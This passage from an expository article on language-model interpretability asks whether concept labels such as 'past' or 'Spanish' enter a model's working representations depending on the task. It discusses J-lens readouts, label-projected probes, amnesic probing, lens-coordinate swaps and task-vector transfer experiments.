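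Nobody has a good explanation for why the instructions have these effects. Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind and contributed to the commentary by Dehaene and colleagues, was surprised that asking a model to think about something made it more prominent than asking the model not to think about it. He says he has no strong hypothesis about the mechanism.

### What priming could explain

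Naming questions differ in how close their wording comes to the label. Suppose that researchers want to know whether "British" enters the working representations. They could ask:

- "Is this British or American English?", which contains the label
- "Which dialect is this?", which contains only the category
- "Where do you think the writer grew up?", which contains neither

If "British" appears in the model's working representations after the first question, that is weak evidence that the task controls which properties enter them, because the question's mention of "British" would probably have been enough. An instruction to imagine that a text has some property has the same weakness if it names the property.

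The second question carries a smaller risk of priming. The prompt about citrus fruits brought up "orange" and "lemon", and lists of animals brought up animals the model had not yet read, so the category "part of speech" could likewise bring up its member "adjective". Priming is a less natural explanation for the tense result, since a question about when events take place need not contain any grammatical term. However, a version that offered "past" and "present" as options would contain the label itself.

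If "British" also appeared after the question about where the writer grew up, the question could not have primed it by naming the label or its category. The model would have had to infer the country from the spelling, which is closer to what task-gated entry is supposed to involve.

Association does not easily explain why the correct label appears, because "part of speech" is as closely related to "noun" and "verb" as it is to "adjective". If the phrase alone produced the label, all three terms should tend to appear more often, whatever the passage. The reported count for this passage covers only adjective labels, so it doesn't show whether grammatical terms in general became more common or only the correct one did. Researchers could test this by putting the same naming question before a passage that calls for a noun. If "adjective" still appeared at about three positions, the question's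 wording would be the likely cause. If "noun" replaced it, the passage must have determined which label appeared.

Another of Gurnee and colleagues' experiments suggests that models do make such a choice. They showed the model a series of past choices between A and B, told it that the latest outcome had made it happy or sad, and asked it to consider repeating or switching its choice. The prompt named both strategies, but at the end of it, only words for the strategy that suited the outcome were strongly present in the J-lens readout. Two words in the same prompt can therefore differ greatly in the readout, depending on what the model has worked out. However, this was a decision task, and the researchers read the J-lens after the model had all the relevant information. A model partway through a passage may still be considering several labels.

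The drop under the ignore instruction also suggests that priming isn't the whole explanation. The ignore and mention conditions both put the concept in the prompt, so they should give similar rates if its presence alone determined the readout. They don't, so what the prompt says about the concept matters too. A request to name a property plausibly has an effect beyond that of its vocabulary, but the drop doesn't show how much of the effect in the six passages the vocabulary doesn't account for.

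A more direct test would add the suspect words to the next-word question, for example "This passage comes from a lesson on parts of speech. What is the next word?" Like the mention instruction, this prompt mentions the category without asking for it. If "adjective" did not appear in the passage's readouts, the phrase alone would not be enough to produce it. If it appeared at three positions again, the phrase could explain the original result without the task. The test would need several wordings and many passages, because the results for counting characters depended so much on phrasing.

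Even when the text stays the same, changing the question changes the words of the prompt. *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models* (2026) avoids this by changing the task inside the model instead. In experiments on models including Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-14B, the prompt contained several facts and an instruction such as "Read fact 1". The researchers added a fixed vector to the activations at the instruction and at all later positions of the input. This shifted the models' responses towards a different fact, although the instruction was unchanged. For comparison, the researchers also made random changes to the activations.

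The same method could keep the next-word question in the prompt while an added vector pushes the model towards naming the tense. If "past" then appeared on the passage's tokens, the words of the prompt could not be responsible. Researchers would need to check the vector, however, because they would probably build it from activations under naming questions. It could carry traces of those questions' words, or of "past" as the answer the model was preparing to give.

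## Probes that detect a property without its name

The label "past" can be missing from a readout because, for example, the model doesn't represent tense at that point, or because it represents tense in a form that the J-lens doesn't turn into a word. To distinguish these cases, researchers need a measure of tense that doesn't rely on the word "past". Gurnee and colleagues built such measures for tense and three other properties, and checked whether each measure rises and falls with the corresponding label.

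### Building a probe and removing the name

Their measurement is one of the simplest kinds of linear probe, a difference of means. The researchers run the model on examples that have the property, such as past-tense sentences, and on examples that lack it, such as present-tense sentences. They average the activations in each group and subtract one average from the other:

d = μ₊ − μ₋, where μ₊ is the average with the property and μ₋ the average without it

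The probe's reading for a new activation h is the dot product d · h, where d is the direction that separates past-tense examples from present-tense ones. The reading is higher the further h lies along d.

A probe built this way may also pick up the property's name. If past-tense sentences raise the label "past" even slightly, the difference between the averages will include some of the direction for that word. The reading will then go up whenever the label does, and the two measurements won't be independent. Gurnee and colleagues therefore found the 25 J-lens vectors that together best approximate d, and projected them out:

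d⊥ = d − Pd, where P projects onto the space that the 25 vectors span

The direction that remains is perpendicular to all 25 vectors, so adding any amount of them to an activation leaves the reading unchanged.

The toy model from earlier shows the effect. Its first number carries the tense and its second carries the label. Suppose past-tense sentences average (3, 0.5) and present-tense sentences average (0, 0), so the difference d is (3, 0.5). The J-lens vector for "past" is (0, 1), and projecting it out of d leaves (3, 0).

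| Activation | Reading with d | Reading with d⊥ |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0): present tense, no label | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 2): present tense, label added | 1 | 0 |
| (3, 0.1): past tense, almost no label | 9.05 | 9 |

With the original probe, the second activation appears to contain a little past tense, although only the label has changed. The projected probe reads zero for that activation.

The projection removes only the 25 names that overlap most with the property, because a probe perpendicular to all the J-lens vectors would have very little left to read. If "yesterday" is not one of those 25, the probe may still respond to it.

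### Imagining that a text is something else

Suppose a model reads a JavaScript function after the instruction "Imagine that the following code is written in Python", and "python" appears in the J-lens readout. The instruction may have changed how the model represents the code itself, making its activations resemble those for real Python, or it may have only added the word to the working representations. Gurnee and colleagues designed an experiment to distinguish these possibilities, using 24 texts in each of four categories.

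| Category | Text | What the model should imagine | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding language | JavaScript code | that it is Python | "python" |
| Tense | a present-tense sentence | that it is in the past tense | "past" |
| Part of speech | a noun | that it is a verb | "verb" |
| Capitalization | a lowercase word | that it is in capitals | "caps" |

Each text also had a real counterpart with the alternative property, such as a piece of Python code. The researchers measured the label's J-lens score and the projected probe's reading on the tokens of each text, and averaged each over the workspace layers. They expressed both in standard deviations from the values without the instruction. Because they used the label's score, a small change near the top-ten cut-off couldn't make a label seem to appear or vanish.

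The instruction to imagine typically raised the label by several standard deviations but left the probe within about one standard deviation of its starting point in every category. Real examples moved the probe by three to six standard deviations but raised the label in only some categories. The contrast was clearest in the tense result mentioned earlier, where the probe rose by six standard deviations while "past" was still far down the J-lens ranking.

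Real past-tense sentences moved the probe without bringing up the label, while the instruction to imagine brought up the label without moving the probe. Psychologists call this pattern a double dissociation and treat it as evidence that two measurements depend on at least partly separate processes. The first result alone might only mean that the label is a less sensitive measure of the same quantity and needs a stronger signal of pastness to appear. The second result conflicts with that explanation, because anything that brought up the label would then have to move the probe even further than the real past-tense sentences did.

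A missing label is therefore poor evidence that the model failed to detect the property. The label "past" can also rise in the readout while the model processes a present-tense sentence, so a label's presence is poor evidence that the text has the property.

The projection partly guarantees that the probe's reading stays flat under the instruction. If the instruction only added the "past" vector to the activations, the reading of a probe perpendicular to that vector couldn't change. The flat reading therefore shows only that the instruction added little else along the direction that separates past-tense sentences from present-tense ones. The instruction may have added something along other directions. A model imagining a sentence in the past tense might represent the imagined tense separately from the actual one, and a probe built from real sentences might not detect it.

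The shift may also be nonzero. If individual texts vary by about one standard deviation, an average over 24 of them has a standard error of about 0.2, so a shift of nearly one standard deviation would be a genuine effect. In a category where real examples move the probe by only three standard deviations, that would be about a third of the shift that real examples produce.

Finally, imagining is an undemanding task, because the model doesn't have to use what it imagines. Asking it to predict what the code would print if it were Python might change the representation of the code more deeply. The instruction to imagine also names the property, so priming could account for much of the rise in the label. Neither point affects the result for real past-tense sentences, where the property is present without its label.

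### What a grammatical probe responds to

Tense is easy to find in other models too. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (Li and Subramani, 2025) probed 25 models. They ranged from BERT, a 2018 Google model that fills in missing words, to Llama-3.1-8B. The study trained two sets of linear probes at every layer, using words from real sentences in six languages. One set predicted a word's inflection, such as past, plural or superlative. The other predicted its lexeme, the base form it belongs to ("walk" for "walked").

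The inflection probes were accurate at every depth. For 14 of the models on English text, they correctly classified 94% to 97% of past-tense forms and 97% to 99% of plurals, averaged over layers. They did worse on rare categories such as superlatives (63% to 91%). Lexemes became harder to recover in later layers, most of all in Turkish, where accuracy fell from about 95% to 25%. Li and Subramani suggest that models retain grammatical features because these constrain which word forms can come next, but keep less information about the identity of the individual word. They add that lexemes may also be harder to predict because there are thousands of them.

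A probe could reach high accuracy just by memorising which words are past-tense forms. To check, Li and Subramani assigned every distinct word form a random category and trained identical probes to predict these categories. A probe that relies on memorisation should do about as well on the random categories as on the real ones. The inflection probes were 40 to 60 percentage points more accurate on the real categories. The lexeme probes had almost no such advantage, so their high accuracy in early layers is weak evidence of how the models organise words.

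Even with this control, a probe can use a subtler shortcut. It can learn that words ending in "-ed" are usually past tense, a rule that also works on words it has never encountered. *Exploring the Role of BERT Token Representations to Explain Sentence Probing Results* (2021) examined which tokens mattered most to probes that classified whole sentences by tense, and found that verb endings such as "-ed" and "-s" had a strong influence at every layer. The probes may have been detecting something closer to spelling than to when the events happened.

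The same could be true of the tense probe in the imagine experiment. The instruction doesn't change the verbs on the page, so the output of a probe that responds to their endings would stay the same whatever the model imagined. Real past-tense sentences contain different verb forms, which would change the output a lot. The model would still be encoding something about tense without its name, but it might be encoding the verb forms rather than when the events take place. The problem is worse for capitalization, because the letters remain lowercase.

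Verbs whose past and present forms are identical would help to settle this. In "They cut the bread yesterday" and "They cut the bread every day", only the time expression shows the tense. The model reads from left to right, so researchers would have to put the time expression first or probe the representation at the end of the sentence. A probe that separated the two sentences could not be relying on the verb's ending, although it might be responding to the word "yesterday" rather than to tense. Li and Subramani note that they did not examine word forms that have several grammatical functions.

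Another limitation of probes is that researchers have to decide in advance what to look for. Gurnee and colleagues also used sparse autoencoders, small networks that learn without labelled examples to break activations down into a few directions from a large dictionary. People then interpret each direction, or feature, from the texts that activate it most. The researchers passed each feature's direction through the J-lens and used excess kurtosis to measure how sharply the scores peaked on a few words. A feature for numeric limits had an excess kurtosis of 20.9, and its top words were forms of "limit" in several languages.

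Most features scored far lower, and the lowest-scoring ones mainly concerned syntax and the surface of the text. A feature for the variable in a loop that counts down scored 0.3, and one for the first digit of a page range in a citation scored 0.5. The top J-lens words for these features were unrelated to what activated them. This supports the view that models represent many text properties in directions that don't correspond to any word. But sparse autoencoders don't necessarily divide a model's representations correctly, and a single feature may mix a nameable part with an unnameable one.

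### Encoded but unused

Two studies from 2020, on models far smaller than Claude, tested whether probes recover information that a network doesn't need or use.

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained networks to decide whether one sentence follows from another. They built a version of the training data in which every main verb was in the past tense, so tense could not help with the decision. For comparison, they trained the same networks on an equally large sample with mixed tenses. They then probed both sets of networks for tense on other sentences, where guessing would be right half the time.

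The probes did almost equally well in both cases. For a network that adds up the vectors of the words in a sentence, accuracy was 82.4% after training on mixed tenses and 82.2% after training on past-tense sentences alone. Results were similar for whether the subject and object were singular or plural. Probe accuracy therefore did not show whether the training task required the property.

Much of the information was there before training began, because the networks started from word vectors that had been trained on other text and already reflected tense. When the researchers started the same type of network from random vectors instead, probing accuracy for tense fell from 84% to 60%. But the networks also encoded some irrelevant information during training. In an artificial task, the network had to compare the first letters of two strings of a's and b's, and the researchers inserted a "c"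 at random into half of the strings. The "c" had no bearing on the answer, yet a probe could detect it at well above chance. Smaller networks retained less of this information.

Unlike the task in these experiments, predicting the next word often requires tense, so a large language model presumably uses it at least sometimes. The finding still applies to individual passages and positions, where a model may carry information about tense that doesn't affect the next word it produces.

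In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested directly whether BERT uses a property, by removing the property and measuring how well BERT could still predict words. They trained a linear probe for the property on BERT's activations and projected out the directions the probe relied on. They then trained another probe on what was left, and repeated this until no probe could do better than always guessing the most common category. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

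| Property removed | Probe accuracy before removal | Word prediction, intact model | After removing the property | After removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, 12 categories | 92.3% | 94.1% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Part of speech, 45 categories | 89.5% | 94.1% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Type of named entity | 93.5% | 94.0% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 94.0% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
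| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 94.0% | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Probes found the beginnings and ends of phrases with over 80% accuracy, against a baseline of about 59%, but removing this information did no harm. Removing part-of-speech information was very harmful. Across the six properties studied, probe accuracy showed no relationship to the damage from removal, though six properties are too few to rule out a modest one.

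"Unused" here means only that the information wasn't used after BERT's final layer. The researchers made these changes to the final activations, so earlier layers could already have used the phrase boundaries. In a related test, removing the same information from the middle layers made word prediction somewhat worse.

That test is closer to next-word prediction, because BERT had to fill in a hidden word. A probe could identify the hidden word's part of speech 84.4% of the time, so BERT encoded that property without seeing the word. Removing the part-of-speech information reduced BERT's accuracy at guessing the word from 57.0% to 33.3%, while removing random directions reduced it only to 54.6%. Accuracy fell from 46.4% to 34.6% for adjectives and from 82.3% to 16.6% for determiners such as "the". The altered model produced "rotate", "say" and "final" where the intact model had correctly supplied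 "and", "of" and "a".

This is good evidence that a model can rely on part of speech without being asked to name it. It doesn't show that BERT did so without using the name. Erasing part of speech removed 240 directions, which could have included any direction for a word such as "adjective". Gurnee and colleagues' projection separates a property from its name, but they used it for reading, not removal.

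The removal method erases only what a linear probe can find, and it can also remove correlated information. Elazar and colleagues tried to measure this unintended loss by giving BERT the correct part of speech back and retraining its final step, which restored performance for the 12 broad categories. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) compared their method with two more precise ones. With the original method, removing random directions did more damage than removing the property in two out of three cases. By Elazar and colleagues' standard, that would be no evidence that the model uses the property. This did not happen with either alternative. One of them, mean projection, removes the direction between the category averages, which is also the direction a difference-of-means probe uses.

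### Does the model use what the tense probe reads?

Claude continued the past-tense passage in the right tense even though "past" was not in the top ten, so something other than a prominent label must have guided its choice of verb. The imagine experiment does not show whether the probe's direction played any part, because Gurnee and colleagues only read the probe and did not remove its direction to check whether the continuations changed.

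Another of their experiments gives a reason for caution. They built probes for facts the model had to work out before it could answer, such as the country a question alludes to. Each country's probe was the average activation over prompts implying that country, minus the average over all the alternatives. They split each probe into a J-space component, which accounted for only 10% to 15% of its variance, and a remainder. Then they swapped one country for another along each part separately, in 90 questions.

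Exchanging the J-space component changed the answer to match the new country in 61% of the questions. Exchanging the remainder did so in 28%, but in only 6% when the researchers held the J-space contents at their original values. So although the remainder was much larger than the J-space component of the probe, it had almost no effect of its own on the answer. The projected tense probe reads this kind of remainder.

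The comparison may be misleading, since the J-space is supposed to support reasoning such as working out an unnamed country, but not continuing a text in the right tense. If the model chooses verb forms without the label, the information about tense has to be somewhere else, and the remainder is an obvious candidate. Researchers could test this by removing d⊥ while the model answers a next-word question, then removing a random direction of the same size for comparison. If only the removal of d⊥ disrupted the tense of the verbs, the probe would have found something that the model uses.

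Experiments on other models have partly tested whether models use the directions that probes find. Li and Subramani added the average difference between two inflections to a word's activation, for example to turn "jumped" into "jumping". In most models, even moderate amounts changed the inflection that their probe detected. But they judged success by the probe alone, without checking what the models then wrote, so a direction that affected only the probe would have counted as a success. They also cite a 2022 study by Lasri and colleagues that did test for use. It found that BERT relies on linear representations of grammatical number to make verbs agree with their subjects, and that it encodes number in separate sets of directions for nouns and verbs. A probe built from nouns could therefore read number accurately and still miss the directions that encode it in verbs.

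## Interventions that swap the property's name inside the model

When a property's label appears in a readout, the model may or may not be using it. Researchers can test this by changing the label inside the model, leaving the rest of the activation alone, and checking which answers change. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues did this for a passage's line length and its language. They did not do it for tense, part of speech or dialect, so the causal evidence for those is indirect.

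### Exchanging two words in an activation

The method is the lens-coordinate swap, which exchanges an activation's amounts of two J-lens vectors. To replace "Spanish" with "French", the researchers place the two words' J-lens vectors side by side as the columns of a matrix V and compute

c = V†h

h′ = h + V(σ(c) − c)

Here h is the activation and c is a pair of numbers, the lens coordinates. These are the weights that bring the weighted sum of the two vectors closest to h, and they are computed by multiplying h by V†, the pseudoinverse of V. The operation σ swaps the two weights, and the second line replaces the original weights with the swapped ones.

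Suppose that activations have three numbers, that the vector for "Spanish" is (1, 0, 0) and that the vector for "French" is (0.6, 0.8, 0). Take the activation (2, 0.4, 5). Both vectors have a zero in third place, so only the first two numbers matter for the fit:

1.7 × (1, 0, 0) + 0.5 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) = (2, 0.4, 0)

The coordinates are therefore 1.7 for "Spanish" and 0.5 for "French". Exchanging them gives

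0.5 × (1, 0, 0) + 1.7 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) = (1.52, 1.36, 0)

and with the third number back in place, the new activation is (1.52, 1.36, 5).

The 5 stands for everything outside the plane of the two vectors. In a real model, that is all but two of its thousands of dimensions. If the model tracks Spanish grammar or spelling there, the swap itself doesn't change that information.

The pseudoinverse is necessary because the two vectors overlap. The J-lens ranks words by dot products, which here are 2 for "Spanish" and 1.52 for "French", and most of the "French" value comes from the overlap. Trying to exchange the dot products directly, by subtracting 0.48 times the "Spanish" vector and adding 0.48 times the "French" vector, would give (1.808, 0.784, 5). The dot products would then be about 1.81 and 1.71, so "Spanish" would still rank higher. The lens-coordinate swap exchanges the dot products exactly,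 giving 1.52 for "Spanish" and 2 for "French".

Later layers might recover the original word from the rest of the activation, so the researchers repeat the swap at many layers and, in most experiments, at every token position. Sometimes they also double the size of the change. In the example, doubling would produce (1.04, 2.32, 5), whose coordinates are −0.7 on "Spanish" and 2.9 on "French". This is no longer an exchange, because the "Spanish" coordinate falls below zero and the "French" coordinate rises well above its original value.

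### What a failed swap means

A swap can leave an answer unchanged even when the model uses the concept. Gurnee and colleagues swapped one word for another inside the model on 16 types of prompt, such as "the capital of France is" and "France is on the continent of". Swapping France for China should make the model answer with China's capital and continent. The prompts covered countries, months, animals and number words, with 48 swaps in each category. The expected new answer was the model's top answer in 76 of the 192 trials, and in 101 when they doubled the swap's strength.

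At normal strength, 42 of the 48 country swaps succeeded and none of the number swaps did. Most failures occurred where the original word's vector had been only weakly present in the activation. The swap exchanges two coordinates, so if both are 0.1, it changes nothing. An unchanged answer is therefore only good evidence that the model doesn't use a label if the label was present in the activation before the swap.

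Nanda gives another reason for caution in *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper*. A J-lens vector only approximates the direction the model uses for a concept, and he expects the error to matter more when researchers alter an activation than when they read it. In the three-number example, the model's own direction for "Spanish" might extend slightly into the third dimension. The swap would then leave part of the concept in place, and a stronger swap would also amplify any part of the vector that doesn't belong to the concept.

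### The part of a concept that the model reports from

A successful swap doesn't show that the J-lens vector is special, because another representation of the same concept might work just as well. Gurnee and colleagues compared the alternatives by asking the model to think of an item from one of 14 categories, such as a sport, and then name it. In one run the model had picked soccer, but it answered "Rugby" after they swapped "Soccer" and "Rugby".

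The researchers then built a vector for each concept without using the J-lens. They recorded the activation just before the model answered a request to talk about the concept, and subtracted the average activation for 100 other concepts. They split each vector into a J-space component, made up of 16 J-lens vectors, and a remainder. The J-space component typically accounted for only 6% to 7% of the variance.

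| What the researchers swapped | Trials in which the new item reached the model's top five answers |
|---|---|
| The words' J-lens vectors | 88% |
| The J-space components of the concept vectors | 59% |
| The remainders | 5% |

Holding the relevant J-lens coordinates at their original values while swapping the remainders reduced the effect from 5% to zero. The few earlier successes apparently depended on later layers reconstructing the word from the remainder.

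The researchers scaled all three changes to the same length. This removed a large advantage of the remainder, which is naturally about four times as long as the J-space component because that component holds only 6% to 7% of the variance. A second experiment suggests that the scaling doesn't account for the result. The researchers added either the J-space component or the remainder to the activations on a prompt, told the model that they might have implanted a thought, and asked it to report any it detected. Adding the J-space component produced a correct report nearly as often as adding the J-lens vector, but adding the remainder rarely did, even at several times the strength.

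This comparison somewhat favors the J-space, because the J-lens selects directions by their effect on output and the task is to output a word. It is more surprising that the other 93% of a concept's representation contributes so little. If the same holds for text properties, a model asked for a passage's tense should need "past", or a similar word, in its working representations before it can answer. Gurnee and colleagues did not test this with their tense probe.

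### Counting the characters in a line

Text with a fixed width, such as an old email or a source-code comment, has a line break every so many characters. To continue it properly, a model has to track how long the lines are, although it receives tokens and not characters. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) found in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* that Claude 3.5 Haiku adds up the lengths of the tokens and represents the running total as a position along a curve that occupies only a few dimensions. Individual features respond to different stretches of the curve, much as place cells in an animal's brain respond to different locations. The model therefore has the count in a form that doesn't depend on number words.

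The later study also tested when number words appear. The model saw a short passage of several lines and was asked to continue it with suitable line breaks, give the character count, or give the first letter of the spelled-out count. The researchers recorded where a two-digit number or a number word reached the J-lens's top three. They also repeated each task with a swap that replaced every number in the forties with the corresponding number in the sixties at every position.

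For one of the passages, the results were:

| Task | Positions with a number label | Answer without the swap | Answer with the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue the passage | 0 | breaks the line at about the right column | breaks it at the same place |
| Give the count | 20 | "46" | "65" |
| Give the count's first letter | more than 20 | "F" | "S" |

Results for all 11 passages followed this pattern. The model did all three tasks correctly in nearly every trial. Number labels were almost absent when the model only had to wrap lines, moderately common when it had to give the count, and most common when it had to give the first letter. The swap reliably changed the answers to both questions but not the line breaks.

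"Sixty-six" would have been the exact counterpart of "forty-six", so the model's answer of 65 was off by one. The swap moved the count into the right range but didn't fully control it. The first-letter question can't reveal this error, because every number in the sixties starts with "s".

This experiment counted any number as a label, whether or not it was the right one. Exchanging the forties for the sixties could move the answer from 46 to 65 only if the model took the count at least partly from those number labels. Association alone therefore wouldn't explain the swap results, though a question about character counts might bring up numbers by association, as the phrase "part of speech" might bring up grammatical terms. Dehaene and colleagues regard the experiment as a demonstration that the same information can pass from automatic to accessible processing on demand.

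The number swaps also succeeded here after failing in all 48 trials of the earlier experiment, probably because the labels were stronger. In the failed trials, number words had the weakest presence of any category, whereas the questions about line length put numbers among the top three words at many positions.

For the same reason, the unchanged line breaks are weaker evidence than they seem. The readout contained no number labels, so the swap exchanged very little and would probably have had no effect whether or not the model could use such labels to wrap lines. It is stronger evidence that the model broke its lines in about the right place while the labels were absent. Researchers could also test this by adding the vector for "sixty" while the model continues the passage. If the lines stayed the same length, the model would not be using the label even though it was present.

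### The language of a passage

The passage-language experiment avoids this weakness, because the label was present under every task. Gurnee and colleagues used eight short prose passages that never stated what language they were in. Each passage came with four kinds of task:

- explicit report, in which the model names the language
- flexible inference, in which it uses the language to work out something else, such as a famous author who wrote in it
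- continuation, in which it writes more of the passage
- anomaly detection, in which it says whether the passage changes language partway through

For a Spanish passage, "Spanish" was among the top three J-lens words in all four tasks. The researchers then replaced "Spanish" with "French" inside the model. When asked to name the language, the model answered "French". When asked for an author, it answered Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. Its word for "hello" changed from "hola" to "bonjour", and its answer for the currency before the euro changed from the peseta to the franc.

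The continuation stayed in fluent Spanish. The model also still detected a French sentence inserted into the Spanish text, although the swap should have made the surrounding text seem French too. Across the eight passages, the swap changed the answers on essentially every report and inference trial but left continuation and detection largely unaffected.

The label "Spanish" appeared about as often in the continuation task as in the others, although continuing the passage didn't require it. In another example from the study, the model had to give the opposite of the Chinese word for "small", and "Chinese" appeared in the readout even though the prompt didn't ask for the language. These results rule out a strict version of task-gated entry, in which every property's label enters the working representations only when a task requires it. For a passage's language, the label is present either way,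 and the task determines whether the model uses it.

The contrast with tense may be partly due to where the question appeared in the prompts. The researchers applied the language swap only to the question's tokens. This could change an answer only if the question came after the passage, so the model must have processed the passage before the task was given. In the tense experiment, the question came first. A model might load the language's name when the passage comes first, in case the task needs it, but might not when a request for a continuation comes first. Putting that request before the Spanish passage would test this.

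The unchanged continuations are also limited evidence, because the swap left "Spanish" in place on the passage's own tokens, where attention could still retrieve it. They show that the model can continue the passage without relying on the label at the question's tokens. To rule out any reliance on the label, the researchers would have to swap it on the passage too, as they did with the numbers.

The result may also depend on the model. *JLence*, a small independent reproduction on open models with up to 9 billion parameters, found that a swap from Spanish to French changed the language the model reported and also made it continue the text in French.

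### Labels that are also the coming answer

In all six paired-question comparisons, the label is the answer to the naming question, so "adjective" might appear in the readout only because the model is about to output it. The J-lens would rank an answer high if the model had prepared it in advance. In that case, the comparisons would show that the model starts preparing its answer while it reads the passage, but not that the label had become available for anything else.

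Answering the objection requires a task in which the model has to use the label without outputting it, such as the first-letter question. The answer to that question is a single letter, yet number labels appeared at more positions than when the answer was the number itself. Swapping these labels also changed the letter the model gave. The labels were there because the model needed the count to work out its answer.

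In the similar happy-or-sad decision task described earlier, the model answered only "A" or "B", while words such as "repeat" or "switch" appeared in the readout. When the researchers swapped these strategy words inside the model, its choice flipped in both versions of the prompt. Nanda finds this example particularly convincing because he sees no good reason for the model to represent "switch" at the end of the prompt except to work out which letter to give.

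A subtler version of the objection is that the vector for an intermediate step might contain a trace of the answer, so that swapping the step also swaps the answer. Gurnee and colleagues tested this with 50 two-step factual questions, such as "How many legs does the animal that spins webs have?" Swapping "spider" for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. Such swaps succeeded in 70% of trials on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, and in 54% on the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

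The researchers swapped either the intermediate word (such as "spider") or the answer (such as "8" for "6") at different ranges of layers in Sonnet 4.5. In the successful trials, the swap of the intermediate word took effect about 17% earlier (the median difference) than the swap of the answer. The model evidently used the intermediate word before it had computed the answer. If the "spider" vector had worked only because it contained some "8", both swaps should have taken effect at the same depth.

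This control gave a different result on the open model Qwen 3.6 27B. Nanda reports in his commentary on the study that when he and two junior researchers repeated the two-step experiment, swapping the answer always worked better than swapping the intermediate word. He suspects that their questions were too easy. If a question links France to Paris, the model might represent both words through a general direction for "Frenchness", and the two swaps would do much the same thing. He considers this explanation unlikely for Claude because of the difference in depth. The Qwen result shows that researchers have to repeat the control for each new model and set of questions.

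Neither kind of control exists for tense, part of speech or dialect. The answer to every naming question about these properties is the label, and Gurnee and colleagues report no experiment in which they swapped "past" for "present" or "British" for "American". In their closest experiment, "past" rose in the readout after the model was instructed to imagine the past tense, but that instruction already contained the word.

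The first-letter question would work for dialect, since "British" and "American" start with different letters. It wouldn't work for tense, because "past" and "present" both start with "p" and end with "t". Asking how many letters are in the tense's name would distinguish them, since "past" has 4 and "present" has 7. If "past" appeared on the passage's tokens under this question, and swapping it for "present" changed the answer from 4 to 7, the label could not be just the upcoming answer. The evidence for tense would then be about as strong as the evidence for line length.

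### Naming a concept and avoiding it

In the opposite task, the model may output any word except the label. Psychologists use tasks like this to separate deliberate control from automatic responses. People can produce a word that something has just brought to mind without knowing why, but they generally have to be aware of the word to avoid it on purpose. Gurnee and colleagues adapted the idea for a language model after Dehaene and Naccache suggested it.

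Their prompts implied a concept without naming it. One implied France by describing a trip with croissants, the Louvre and a famous iron tower. The model had to name either the country described or a country *not* described. The researchers kept the 63 items on which the model gave the implied concept with a probability of at least 0.85 when asked to name it and at most 0.15 when asked to avoid it. They then deleted the concept's J-lens vector from the activations, either in the early workspace layers or in the late ones.

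| Layers where the researchers deleted "France" | When the model should name France | When the model should avoid France |
|---|---|---|
| Early (38–54) | almost no change | says "France" about five times as often |
| Late (75–92) | says "France" less often | says "France" even less often than before |

In the late layers, the label pushes the model towards outputting the word whatever the task, as the coming-answer objection predicts, and deleting the label makes the word less likely. In the early layers, the same label helps the model keep the word out of its answer. Dehaene and Naccache compare this with how the prefrontal cortex suppresses strong but unwanted responses in humans and other primates. An equally large change involving another concept from the same category affected avoidance only slightly, so general disruption doesn't explain the result.

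The fivefold increase starts from a low level because items on which the model often failed to avoid the word were excluded. Even so, it is direct evidence that a label can matter to a task when it is not the answer the model is about to give.

However, deleting "France" from the early layers barely affected the model's ability to name France, presumably because later layers could recover the word from the rest of the activation. So when a model is asked to name something, the label can appear in the early readout without being necessary for the answer. The same might be true of "past" when a model is asked about the time of events.

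The layers in which a label appears could help show what the model uses it for. The paired-question counts pool all the workspace layers, so they don't show whether a label appears early or late. If "past" appeared only from about layer 75 onwards, the model would probably be preparing it as an answer, but if it was already present between layers 38 and 54, the model could be using it for something else. Gurnee and colleagues could check this by recounting their existing readouts layer by layer.

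## Task-dependent access measured with other methods

The readouts and swaps described so far all rely on J-lens vectors, so a flaw in the lens could distort them all. Other researchers, using methods that involve neither the lens nor a list of words, have found a similar gap between the information a model holds and the information it can apply to a task. Their experiments concern tasks, authorship, fictional characters and facts, but none measures whether a grammatical label such as "past" appears.

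### Moving a task from one prompt to another

A language model can infer a task from examples. After "Q: true A: false" and a few more pairs of opposites, it will probably answer "Q: hot A:" with "cold", even though the prompt never asks for opposites. *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (Li, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) examined where in a prompt Gemma 3 models hold such a task in a form they can act on. It used 14 simple tasks, including giving antonyms, naming capitals and counting items in a list.

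Their main measure is transfer:

1. The model reads several examples of a task, followed by an arbitrary query. The researchers record the activation at the last colon, just before the answer. This activation is called a task vector.
2. The model starts on a new prompt that contains one query, such as "Q: hot A:", and no examples.
3. The researchers overwrite the activation at the same colon and layer with the task vector, and let the model finish.

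If the model now answers "cold", the vector has transferred the task, because nothing else in the new prompt indicates that the answer should be an opposite. The vector can't just contain the answer, since the first prompt had a different query.

For comparison, the researchers trained linear classifiers to identify the task from an activation. Such a classifier may pick up a trace that the model ignores, so its success shows only that the model encodes the task. Transfer succeeds only if the model's later layers turn the activation into the right behaviour, so it shows that one activation is enough to make the model use the task information.

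Transfer worked at the colon before the answer, and for 12 of the 14 tasks it improved as the first prompt included more examples. Transfer was close to zero for most tasks at the other four formatting tokens (the "Q", the colon after it, the line break and the "A"), but the classifiers identified the task almost perfectly at all of these tokens, even among tasks that shared a vocabulary. A form of the task that the model can use therefore seems to appear just before each answer and then fade, while information that identifies the task remains. Li and colleagues found much the same in Qwen3 models.

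The researchers moved each activation to the matching token in the new prompt, for example from one "Q" to another, so the near-zero results have two possible explanations. The activation at "Q" may not contain the task in a usable form, or the model may not use that position when it answers. To distinguish these, the researchers also moved activations from other tokens to the colon before the answer. Some of these activations, such as the one from the colon after "Q", then partly restored the task. The two kinds of representation therefore differ in degree.

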